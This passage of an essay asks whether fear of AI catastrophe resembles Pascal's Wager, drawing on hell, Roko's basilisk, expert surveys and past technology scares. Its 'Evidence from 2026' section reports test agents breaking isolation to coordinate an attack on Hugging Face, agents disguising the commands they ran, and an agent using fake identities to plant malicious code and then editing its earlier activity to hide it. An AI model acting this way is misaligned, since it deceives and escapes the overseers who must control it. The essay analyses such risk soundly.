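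Tables for the Wager usually leave out the suffering caused by fear of hell, because they count only what happens after death and what the believer gives up beforehand. *The Emotional Toll of Hell* presents cross-national and experimental evidence that belief in hell lowers well-being. The cross-national comparison has the usual problem that countries also differ in other ways, but expecting eternal torture is clearly unpleasant, and the threat does this harm whether or not hell exists.

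*Scrupulosity* is an obsessive fear of sin or damnation, which clinicians usually regard as a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder. People with this condition may repeatedly pray, confess or ask for reassurance, but the relief soon wears off. This limits the earlier argument that someone who has already heard a threat should keep investigating it, because Good's theorem assumes that people respond rationally to what they learn. For someone with scrupulosity, more checking may prolong the fear however good the evidence is, and treatment is likely to help more than a better argument.

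### Readers of the basilisk

In his post about the basilisk, Roko mentioned someone who had nightmares about the idea. Journalists emphasized the fear it caused much more, and in 2014 *Slate* called the basilisk "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time".

Gwern, a longstanding LessWrong user, disagreed. "Only a few LWers seem to take the basilisk very seriously," he wrote, adding that the outsiders who were sure they knew whom it affected did not know any such people. This is one member's impression, and LessWrong had banned the topic, which would have discouraged frightened readers from speaking up. But nobody has produced a count that contradicts him. The evidence suggests only that the basilisk badly upset some people and that most of those who discussed it did not change their lives.

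Singler's study of the basilisk as implicit religion examines its likeness to religious stories, not how many people feared it. The parallels are an all-powerful judge, a duty to help bring about its arrival, and punishment for those who knew and did nothing. Auerbach went further in *Slate*, writing that for Yudkowsky and many LessWrong users the arrival of superintelligence amounts to the arrival of God in machine form. This resemblance may explain why the story spreads so well, but it doesn't show how many people believed it or whether the argument is sound.

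Much of the visible compliance is a joke. A press release for a Grimes song promised that future AI overlords would notice who had listened to it and be less likely to delete those listeners' offspring. Some people give a similar reason for saying "please" and "thank you" to chatbots. Both acts take little effort, and people also say these words out of ordinary good manners, so politeness by itself is not a sign of fear.

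At least one person has taken such a threat seriously. In 2025 *The New York Times* reported that Ziz LaSota, a blogger associated with a small group known as the Zizians, had been preoccupied with Roko's basilisk. The newspaper quoted her blog, where she wrote that she had come to believe a coalition of all unfriendly AIs would have her "tortured until the end of the universe" if she persisted in trying to save the world. This almost reverses Roko's scenario, because LaSota feared punishment for doing too much, not too little. The near-opposite threat came from the same family of ideas, and it frightened her instead of cancelling the original one.

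Prosecutors have charged several people associated with the group over violent deaths. The passage from LaSota's blog describes a fear but does not connect it with violence, so it gives no grounds for saying that the basilisk caused the later deaths. Anna Salamon, the director of the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation with close ties to LessWrong, gave the newspaper a broader explanation. She described an "all-or-nothing" outlook in which AI will either bring utopia or kill everybody, and thought this was already partway to the dynamics of a doomsday cult.

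## Is concern about AI catastrophe a Pascal's Wager?

Fear that AI will kill everyone extends well beyond small groups such as LaSota's. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, because he thought its work was too dangerous. His colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10%, according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. To some critics, this sounded like Pascal's Wager.

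### Huge stakes and disputed odds

The most serious complaint concerns the arithmetic. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* argues that once a calculation includes human extinction, almost any sacrifice to prevent it looks tolerable. But the severity of an outcome is little indication of how likely it is.

In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, published on Pluralistic, Cory Doctorow describes his public debate in April 2026 with Yoshua Bengio, one of the inventors of modern AI techniques. Bengio repeatedly said that if AI might become superhuman and do terrible things, it would be wildly irresponsible not to take precautions. Doctorow thought this was Pascal's Wager again. Defector compared the warnings from Anthropic's staff to Roko's basilisk, because both treat a future AI as something people have to accommodate and cannot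 refuse to build. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, or they become like religious arguments.

Together these critics describe an argument with the form of Pascal's Wager: extinction would be worse than any precaution, and nobody can show that its probability is zero, so we should accept every precaution, however burdensome. If people worried about AI reason this way, the criticism is fair. The same argument would justify stopping any technology if somebody could tell a frightening enough story about it.

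### Is 10% a tiny probability?

The usual reply is that people worried about AI catastrophe do not base their concern on a tiny chance of an enormous loss. Thing of Things' *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* describes asking people who work on AI safety how likely human extinction is in the next decade. They gave figures such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and occasionally 99%. Nobody said that the chance was one in a sextillion but that the number of future people made up for it. The essay's own guess is about 1%, roughly the share of Americans who are in prison, and people reason about chances of that size all the time.

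At such probabilities, the expected-value argument for reducing the risk works without infinite stakes. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute although he was unsure how worried to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) points out that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This figure is a thousandth of the people now alive and excludes everyone who might be born later.

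Concern about AI catastrophe differs from a Pascal's mugging because it doesn't depend on astronomical stakes. If AI threatened eight million people instead of eight billion, a 1% chance would still mean 80,000 expected deaths, which most governments would want to prevent. A mugger's threat to the same eight million people would be negligible at a credence of 1 in 10²⁰, so his argument works only because he can name a larger number.

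*Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* adds that people use the label "Pascal's Wager" selectively. Nobody applies it to the fear that the war in Ukraine could turn nuclear, and people tend to use it when a conclusion would require them to change how they live.

People who sincerely give such numbers are therefore not making Pascal's mistake, but giving a number doesn't show that it is right, since a preacher could also say that the chance of hell is 10%.

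### Four questions about a threat

To tell a wager from an ordinary risk, one can ask how high the credence is, whether evidence can change it, whether an opposite hypothesis has equal support, and whether anyone gains by making the claim.

| | Hell | The mugger | Roko's basilisk | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How high is the credence? | Anything from near zero to near certainty | Far below one in a billion | Tiny, because six premises all have to hold | Mostly between about 0.4% and 25% in surveys |
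| Can evidence change it? | Argument and scripture can, but no observation in this life settles it | Yes, but he offers none | Barely, because nobody can inspect the AI | Yes, through tests, incidents and forecasts that fall due |
| Is an opposite equally supported? | Rival religions have scriptures too | Nearly | Rival AIs could make contrary demands | In part, because doing without AI has dangers |
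| Who gains by the claim? | Some preachers and churches | The mugger | Almost nobody | AI companies, safety groups and authors on both sides |

Pascal's mugger fails every part of the test. Roko's basilisk passes the last part, since Roko made no money from his post, which shows that a claim can be bad even when the person making it has nothing to gain. A warning is weaker evidence when the person giving it stands to gain from it, but any independent evidence is just as strong.

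Of the three cases compared with AI catastrophe, hell is the difficult one. It resembles AI catastrophe more closely than the other two do, and it doesn't always involve tiny probabilities, because some people have a high credence in it.

### What researchers estimate

The research group AI Impacts published its latest survey of AI researchers in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading journals and conferences. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. In its general question, AI Impacts asked for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier,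 and the mean was 18.3%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* notes that a quarter of the answers were at or below 1% and a quarter were at or above 25%.

These figures cover both extinction and outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported objections to how an earlier round framed the question, while AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. The response rate was 10%, and worried researchers may have been more likely to answer.

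A different panel gave lower figures for a different outcome. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers, which depend on how fast AI improves.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2050 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
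|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Definitions of catastrophe vary a great deal. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. This is much less alarming than it sounds, because a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) similarly reports that "doom" means literal extinction to some insiders and something less to others.

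The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks we can learn little about the world from such numbers. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes her comparison of two earlier studies. In one, nine forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200. In the other, the estimate for extinction by the end of this century was 0.38%. Predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", she writes, though she suspects the lower estimate is closer to the truth.

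She is right that estimates vary widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that when AI Impacts put its question to 1,321 researchers in 2023, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The 50 Nordic researchers polled in November 2026 were just as divided, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Three mathematicians at one Swedish university answered between 60% and 80%, others found the evidence very weak, and still others said that nobody knew enough to give a figure.

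Agreement between estimates can also mislead. Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question, and their median answer was 10%, with little variation. But 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models were probably repeating published human estimates, and it would be a mistake to count their answers as independent evidence.

Ignorance on this scale is a reason to distrust the second digit of anyone's estimate, or perhaps the first, but it does not make the probability tiny. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the researchers know nothing and the real risk is zero, but thinks there is a 1% chance that their median estimate of 10% is right. That person's overall credence in catastrophe is 0.1%, which still means about eight million expected deaths. To reach a probability as small as the mugger's, the person would have to be almost completely certain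 that the researchers are wrong, and Véliz's argument from cluelessness cannot support such certainty.

But this calculation also works for any other belief that many educated people hold, including belief in hell. If AI catastrophe belongs in a different category, it must be because of the second part of the test.

### Evidence from 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR, an evaluation group that OpenAI did not pay for the work. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them worked together on the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent appeared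 to run one command while running another.

In a second incident, during tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to persuade one of the project's real maintainers to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

These incidents bear on one part of the case for concern, the claim that AI systems will evade control and deceive people while pursuing goals that nobody gave them. Someone who thinks such events are three times as likely if AI is heading towards catastrophe as they would be otherwise should raise a 1% credence in catastrophe to about 3%. Someone who thinks they are equally likely either way should not change their credence. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that the Hugging Face attack felt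 more than halfway to a full AI takeover, but another expert could reasonably judge the agents' behaviour differently.

The incidents provide much less evidence about whether an AI could kill everyone. The Hugging Face agents had found a way to work out the answers to their test, and nothing in METR's findings suggests that they were trying to hurt anybody. Eric Xing, a computer scientist who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that making a deadly virus takes far more than a design, because a single misplaced step can ruin the process. Such difficulties should lower a person's credence that an AI could kill everyone, while successful experiments with AI-run laboratories should raise it.

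This partly answers Khlaaf's demand for falsifiability. Nobody could confirm extinction afterwards, but people can check the claims that lead up to it. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. The experts also gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would come by 2031. If the incidents stop and the harm never arrives, forecasters should become less worried. Someone who would stay concerned after every reassuring result is in Pascal's position, because Pascal began by saying that reason could decide nothing.

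### Do the people who give warnings profit from them?

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, observes that warnings of AI catastrophe returned to the news just as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Véliz suspects that some people issue these warnings partly as marketing. Defector adds another possible motive, the pleasure of believing that one's work will decide the fate of humanity.

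These motives are real, but some of them conflict. A company that calls its own product deadly may impress investors, but it also invites regulators to stop the product, and companies have an even more obvious interest in calling their products safe. Coxon gave up his job. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Christiano may have professional reasons for wanting to be heard, and he may also be right.

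It is sensible to discount what companies say about the risk, whether they call it high or low, and rely more on people with less at stake. AI Impacts thinks its survey under-represents researchers at the leading companies because those companies now publish less. That makes the survey more useful here. Some insiders give even higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) mentions one OpenAI employee who reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% if nobody regulates or slows AI.

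### Wagers for building AI faster

In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020), the philosopher Derek Leben accepts that AI might destroy humanity and that this could be an infinite loss. But he argues that humanity might also die out because it never built a superintelligent AI to protect it. If both catastrophes are plausible, he holds, their infinite losses cancel. Only the finite benefits of AI remain, such as an end to poverty and disease, so he concludes that we should build it.

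As with Martin's gods, the losses do not cancel out, so it matters which catastrophe is more likely. Leben also compares building AI with never building it, although most people worried about AI want to delay it or build it more carefully.

In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a one in six chance of existential catastrophe from all causes in the next century, including a one in ten chance from AI. That leaves about 7% for the other causes, or about 0.7% per decade. If a safe superintelligence would remove all those other dangers, waiting ten years for it would add a risk of about 0.7%. The delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by more than that, for example from 10% to 9%. These numbers are guesses, but they show that the opposite hypothesis adds a risk to weigh against the benefit of delay and does not make the two equal.

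Doctorow's best objection applies to wagers of this kind. He writes that companies have spent more than $1.4 trillion on AI and want to spend trillions more, and asks, "how do you know when you've lost?" If one larger data centre might always produce a sufficiently glorious AI, no disappointing result could show that the money was wasted. An investor can avoid this problem by saying in advance what result would make them stop.

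The rest of the test gives mixed results. The credence that AI will bring large benefits is high, and evidence can change it. But those who predict unlimited benefits often sell the product. The opposite hypothesis, that AI will bring catastrophe, also has unusually good support here, because both outcomes depend on the same abilities. As a reader of Hanania's article remarked, an AI clever enough to cure every disease is also much more likely to be capable of killing us. Anyone who raises their credence in utopia because they expect AI to have such abilities should also raise their credence in catastrophe.

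### Where the comparison holds

Some arguments about AI risk resemble Pascal's. Bostrom argued in 2013 that reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. He assumed that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. A millionth of a percentage point is 1 in 10⁸, so the expected gain is 10⁸ lives. The probability is tiny, and the expected gain is large almost entirely because the assumed number of people is so large.

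High estimates of the danger weaken this argument. If humanity faces a 10% risk of extinction in every century, it will last about ten more centuries on average, which is far too short for 10¹⁶ people to live. To keep that number, one has to assume that the risk will soon fall almost to zero and stay there. A 10% risk is therefore too high for concern about people now alive to be a Pascal's Wager, but it makes the appeal to vast future populations more speculative.

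Philosophers disagree about how much such appeals can justify. *Longtermism* is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our acts affect the very distant future. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, models how hard those effects are to predict and concludes that the case for longtermism may depend either on plausible but far from obvious empirical claims or on a tolerance for fanaticism. Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, suggests that the long-term future outweighs everything else in fewer decisions than longtermists suppose.

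A second resemblance is that one person has only a small chance of changing the outcome. A reader who works in AI safety told Thing of Things that the best version of the Pascal's Wager charge grants that extinction is fairly likely but says that a typical person has a vanishingly small influence on it. If 10,000 people together could lower the risk by one percentage point, each would lower it by an average of one in a million, which is worth about 8,300 lives in expectation. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* replies that if small individual effects were a reason to do nothing, nobody would work on any large problem.

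That reply is convincing if the 10,000 people lower the risk, since each then makes a small change to a substantial probability, like Tarsney's voters. But their work might raise the risk instead. Benthall notes that fear of AI catastrophe helped to motivate many of the founders of today's AI companies, and critics of those companies would say they have increased the danger. If someone cannot tell whether their work helps or harms, multiplying by eight billion only makes that uncertainty matter more.

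The comparison is closest when people imagine AI causing suffering on an astronomical scale. The imagined harm can be made as large as one likes, and nobody has a way to estimate its probability. Such scenarios can even reverse the case for preventing extinction. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, argues that efforts to secure a long happy future also make a long miserable one somewhat more likely. If an effort adds one percentage point to the chance of the happy future and a tenth of a point to the chance of an equally extreme miserable one, someone who gives the worst outcomes more than ten times as much weight as the best should prefer that humanity die out. Pettigrew expects most readers to find this conclusion troubling and examines ways to resist it. A small change in one's attitude to risk can therefore reverse the conclusion of an argument based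 on enormous futures.

### Sampson's dilemma

The philosopher Eric Sampson argues that effective altruists should take hell as seriously as other catastrophes. His summary of the argument, posted by AgentMa (2025) in *Effective Altruism, Disaster Prevention, and the Possibility of Hell*, describes a *religious catastrophe* in which trillions of people go to hell for rejecting the true religion. Sampson thinks this would be worse than extinction, because hell never ends, and at least as probable as the disasters that effective altruists work to prevent. He concludes that they should either fund missionaries or stop giving priority to risks such as nuclear war and AI.

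His evidence for the probability is that about 57% of people are Christians or Muslims, that millions report religious experiences, and that 18.83% of philosophers in a 2020 survey accepted or leaned towards theism. He says that if a third of those philosophers believe in hell, then so do 6% of "the most skeptical people on the planet".

Cody Fenwick, replying to the summary, finds a flaw in that last step: the 6% of philosophers who believe in hell need not be as sceptical as philosophers may be on average. He adds that stories of hell are just what people would invent to control others, and that many believers reject them. He puts the probability of hell below that of an asteroid strike, which is one in a million this century on Ord's figures. These are good reasons for doubt, but they hardly justify that much confidence.

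Fenwick also considers the problem intractable, because a missionary for the wrong religion might send people to hell. This is only partly true. Suppose someone has a credence of 2% in a god who damns all non-Christians and 1% in a god who damns all non-Muslims. An unbeliever then faces a 3% risk of hell, a Muslim 2% and a Christian 1%, so converting an unbeliever to either religion lowers the risk, even though the missionary's religion may be wrong. The calculation changes if some god prefers honest doubters, which brings back Duncan's problem of weighing scripture against morality.

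Another reader, Ozzie Gooen, asked why Sampson stops at familiar religions. One could imagine a faith in which infinitely many people suffer whenever one person sins. A tie-breaking rule like Schlesinger's does not help Sampson, because the stakes are not equal. If the largest stakes take priority, the money should go to the invented faith.

A better answer is that work on AI safety can be tested. A test next month could show that a safety method fails, whereas two thousand years of missionary work have not shown whether any convert escaped hell. Someone who cares how reliably they can learn whether an intervention works may therefore fund AI safety but not missions. But people who prioritize extinction only because nothing finite could outweigh it can't give this answer. By their reasoning, an infinite harm takes priority even when there is less evidence about what prevents it. Under Sampson's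 dilemma, they must either put saving people from hell first or give up the astronomical argument.

### Gene splicing, a collider and the first atomic bomb

Biologists faced a possible catastrophe in the 1970s, when they learned to move genes between organisms. A critic named Mazzocchi called for a total ban, however small the chance that someone would create a germ against which humans had no defence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this position amounts to giving the disaster a utility of minus infinity. The philosopher Stephen Stich objected in 1978 that a rule against everything that might conceivably end in catastrophe would permit almost nothing. Biologists had met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on precautions that matched the estimated danger of each kind of experiment. Regulators later relaxed the rules as evidence of safety accumulated.

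Leben describes a similar dispute from 2008, when the chemist Otto Rössler went to court to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because it might create a black hole and swallow the Earth. Most physicists thought this extremely unlikely, and none called it impossible. They had strong evidence, because cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth at higher energies for billions of years. In 1942 Hans Bethe and others had considered whether an atomic explosion could set the atmosphere alight. They calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could release it, and the first test went ahead three years later.

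AI developers cannot work out in advance whether a more capable model will stay under control, because they have no equivalent of the cosmic ray evidence or Bethe's calculation. They are closer to the biologists of 1975, who could not rule out the danger and took graded precautions while they learned more.

Thing of Things goes further and says that we should press ahead only with technologies that we know for certain won't cause extinction. This is Mazzocchi's rule, and it would have ruled out running the collider. A 1% risk supports strong precautions without that rule, and the harm those precautions do still matters. Suppose that slowing AI down would lower the risk from 1% to 0.9%, saving about eight million lives in expectation, but would also delay medicines that would have saved ten million. The slowdown would then be a mistake. If we included Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future people, the same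 slowdown would save ten trillion lives in expectation, and no delay to medicine could outweigh that.
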